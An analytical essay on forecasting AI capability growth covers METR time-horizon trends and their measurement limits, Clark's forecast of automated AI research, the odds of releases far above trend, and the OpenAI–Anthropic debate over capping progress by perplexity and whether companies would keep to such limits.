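Greenblatt had thought AI progress in 2025 might be much faster than it was. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he recalls reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by that August, but they did not reach it. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. He saw no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4.

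Todd suggested testing whether Mythos Preview was the start of an acceleration by checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. He thought a fluke or an unusually large increase in training computation was more likely. Releases over the following months stayed close to the industry's trend line, so his test would have pointed to a one-off jump. Half a year later, METR reached the opposite conclusion about Anthropic, partly by using models that were not available to the public.

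Ajeya Cotra's forecast of time horizons was also too low. In January 2026, her median for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week of 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's January range, although METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

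A model that can complete week-long tasks in METR's tests may manage only much shorter tasks in a company's ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon in *AI 2027* was more than 110 times as long as either. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about a year and a half of progress. A constant gap would only delay the milestones in *AI 2027*, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that benchmarks also exaggerate how fast AI is improving.

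### Clark's 60% by the end of 2028

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, forecast in *Automating AI Research* at least a 60% chance that AI research without any human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. He means an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor by itself.

Clark bases his forecast on many benchmarks, each of which he admits is flawed. One measures how much models can speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. On another benchmark, which tests fine-tuning, the best AI systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for human-made models. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he argues that it may not need to, because AI research advances mostly through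 methodical engineering.

It is too early to say whether Clark was right. He did not expect full automation in 2026, and METR's evidence from Anthropic, which mostly shows AI helping people, is consistent with that. He thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, though. His main forecast will be hard to judge even in 2028, because people can disagree about whether a system that has never built its successor "could plausibly" do so. Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expect a similar milestone about a year before Clark's deadline.

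### Three ways to forecast the next release

A forecaster can extend one straight line through all past models, fit a line whose slope can change and extend only its most recent part, or model how better AI speeds up research. The simplified data set below shows how much this choice affects the forecast. It starts at zero in October 2024 and rises at Anthropic's approximate rates of progress on its internal index, 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterward.

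| Month | Points |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 0 |
| April 2025 | 7.5 |
| October 2025 | 15 |
| April 2026 | 29.5 |
| October 2026 | 44 |

A single line through these five points rises by 22 points a year. The second method uses the recent slope of 29. For the third, suppose that the current pace of 29 points a year doubles with every *D* points gained, as in the earlier example of a leader and its followers:

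$$C(t) = -D\,\log_2\!\left(1 - \frac{29\,t\ln 2}{D}\right)$$

*C* is the gain since October 2026, and *t* is time in years. The pace roughly doubled while Anthropic gained the last 29 points, so 29 is a natural first guess for *D*. A value of 58 would mean weaker feedback.

| Method | December 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 45 | 63 |
| Changed slope | 49 | 73 |
| Feedback, *D* = 58 | 49 | 80 |
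| Feedback, *D* = 29 | 49 | 93 |

The highest and lowest forecasts for October 2027 are 30 points apart, or two years of progress at the old rate. But the last three methods give almost the same forecast for December, so a release then could not show which of them is right. The changed-slope and stronger-feedback forecasts would take nearly eight months to differ by six points, which is about the size of the ordinary scatter. The feedback forecast is also very sensitive to *D*. If the pace doubled every 20 points, the forecast would become infinite in just under a year.

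Forecasters who start from the same evidence can therefore get quite different dates. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
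| Feedback model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last method, the authors ran their model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the forecast later, because it implied that AI's contribution was growing more slowly than in most of those runs. Few runs had produced a 1.7-fold speed-up, so the runs that were kept may match METR's estimate for the wrong reasons. The authors could not establish why the model had been wrong. Their straight-line forecasts still put the milestone in 2027, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on the feedback model.

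For the public index, a line with one change of slope in 2024 is still a sensible default for the next few months, but the slope needs updating. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year was based on models up to June 2026, and Ivanov cites a newer estimate of 16.6 in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Newer models and Epoch AI's new statistical method could both have contributed to the increase.

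### The chance of a release far above trend

Epoch AI's reasoning trend projected a score of 168.8 for early December 2026, with a 90% range for the next record-setting model that reached 175.0, so one such model in 20 should score more than 6.2 points above the trend. If the scatter above the trend follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is about 3.8 points (6.2/1.645). A model released six months ahead of trend would score 7 points above it, or 1.86 standard deviations, and the probability of a model scoring at least that far above the trend would be about 3%.

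A bell curve fitted to ordinary releases doesn't account for new methods such as the one behind o1, which put OpenAI sixteen months ahead of the old trend. There was one such method in the 3.7 years after GPT-4's release. With a new record about every seven weeks, that gives each record-setting model a roughly 3.6% chance of using a new method, which is added to the chance of a large lead from the bell curve. The right-hand column is calculated on the assumption that a new method always puts a model more than nine months ahead.

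| Months ahead of trend | Ordinary scatter only | Including new methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 21% |
| 5 | 6% | 10% |
| 6 | 3% | 7% |
| 9 | 0.3% | 4% |

The estimated probabilities of large jumps come almost entirely from a single event in 2024, so the true figures could easily be several times higher or lower. Treating a year's seven or eight releases as independent would also give the wrong chance of a jump for the whole year, because an error in the trend line affects them all.

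An outdated slope makes large jumps look more likely than they are. If progress is 16.6 points a year but a forecaster keeps using 14, the typical model will be 2.6 points above the forecaster's line after a year. The chance of seeing a "six-month jump" then rises from 3% to 12%, although nothing unusual has happened.

### When the hard tasks run out

Forecasters also need to measure new models, which has become harder. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, by fitting a curve to its successes on tasks of different lengths. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, its time horizon is longer than the longest task.

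Suppose the five longest tasks each take a person 16 hours, and that a model's horizon at 50% success is five times its horizon at 80%. Based on those five tasks alone, the model's estimated horizon at 50% success is about 26 hours if it completes three of them and 80 hours if it completes four. If it completes all five, the estimate has no upper limit. A single lucky success can therefore look like a large jump in capability.

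METR's published error ranges have widened. In January, METR (2026) wrote that the ranges had historically spanned about a factor of two in each direction. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the estimate was about 12 hours and the range was 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the top of that range is almost nine months of progress above the estimate, so even a jump equal to six months of progress would fit inside the range.

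The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than those in the original set. These extend the scale, but few people can attempt them, so METR has to estimate some of the human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in these times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could all be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than its estimate for any one model, but measuring a jump depends on that estimate.

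METR's scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes to o1's of about 40 minutes was in this easier range.

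METR's update also tested models on work that needs judgement, where they scored poorly. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work that needs judgement may matter most for automated research, but while every model scores zero on designing evaluations, a jump in that ability could go unnoticed until a model produces a useful one.

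### Limiting steps by agreement

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed controlling the size of jumps in AI capability in advance. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use perplexity as a common measure of progress. He wanted each company to adopt common limits and cross one only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, measured by perplexity.

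Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaging over *N* tokens gives the loss *L*:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

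OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

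A limit on perplexity would cover both better algorithms and larger training runs, whereas a limit on computation would cover only the larger runs. It would also apply before reinforcement learning and release, so a company could discover that it was about to make a large step before anyone used the finished model. But, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A small drop in perplexity could therefore still bring a large increase in what a model can do.

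The largest jump in the public record would not have triggered such a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the test set is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period.

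Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. He pointed out that each company tests its models on its own code, so the loss figures are not comparable. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. The 15.5-point difference came from training after pretraining and would equal about a year of progress at the usual pace. Kaplan warned that if companies limited only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which may be more dangerous.

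Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if perplexity stopped improving. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores on the public index rose by 6.9 points a year at constant perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Such a limit would therefore at most halve the pace, and the estimated share of progress that would continue ranges from 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put much more effort into other ways of improving their models.

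A limit could cause the kind of jump it is meant to prevent. If companies stayed below the limit for a year while they bought chips and developed better algorithms, they could make a year's worth of gains in the first training run after the limit was lifted. Several small limits would reduce this risk, but only if companies had to stop and show adequate safeguards at each one.

### Would competitors keep to the limits?

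A company that slows down alone loses customers and perhaps its lead, but it loses much less if its rivals accept the same limit. OpenAI paused its most capable training in September and said that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves that help their rivals judge where they stand. These curves also let each company see sooner whether others are holding back, which makes voluntary restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

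However, companies could easily cheat. Under OpenAI's proposal, each company would measure itself on private code, and The Rupture Brief reports that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks. A company could also raise its measured perplexity on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It can be as capable as any other model, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to text containing a Z. Kaplan suggests evaluators who work inside the companies. They could choose the test data and look for such tricks, but they would need access to models that companies now keep secret.

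The limits would hold back the leader most, because it would reach each one first and have to wait while its rivals caught up. A four-month lead could disappear within four months. Followers therefore have more reason to agree to the limits than the leader does, at least until they reach them. A company that expects automated research to widen its lead would give up the most. The leader would also want the same rule to bind Google and the Chinese companies, since a rival outside the agreement could overtake the signatories while they waited.
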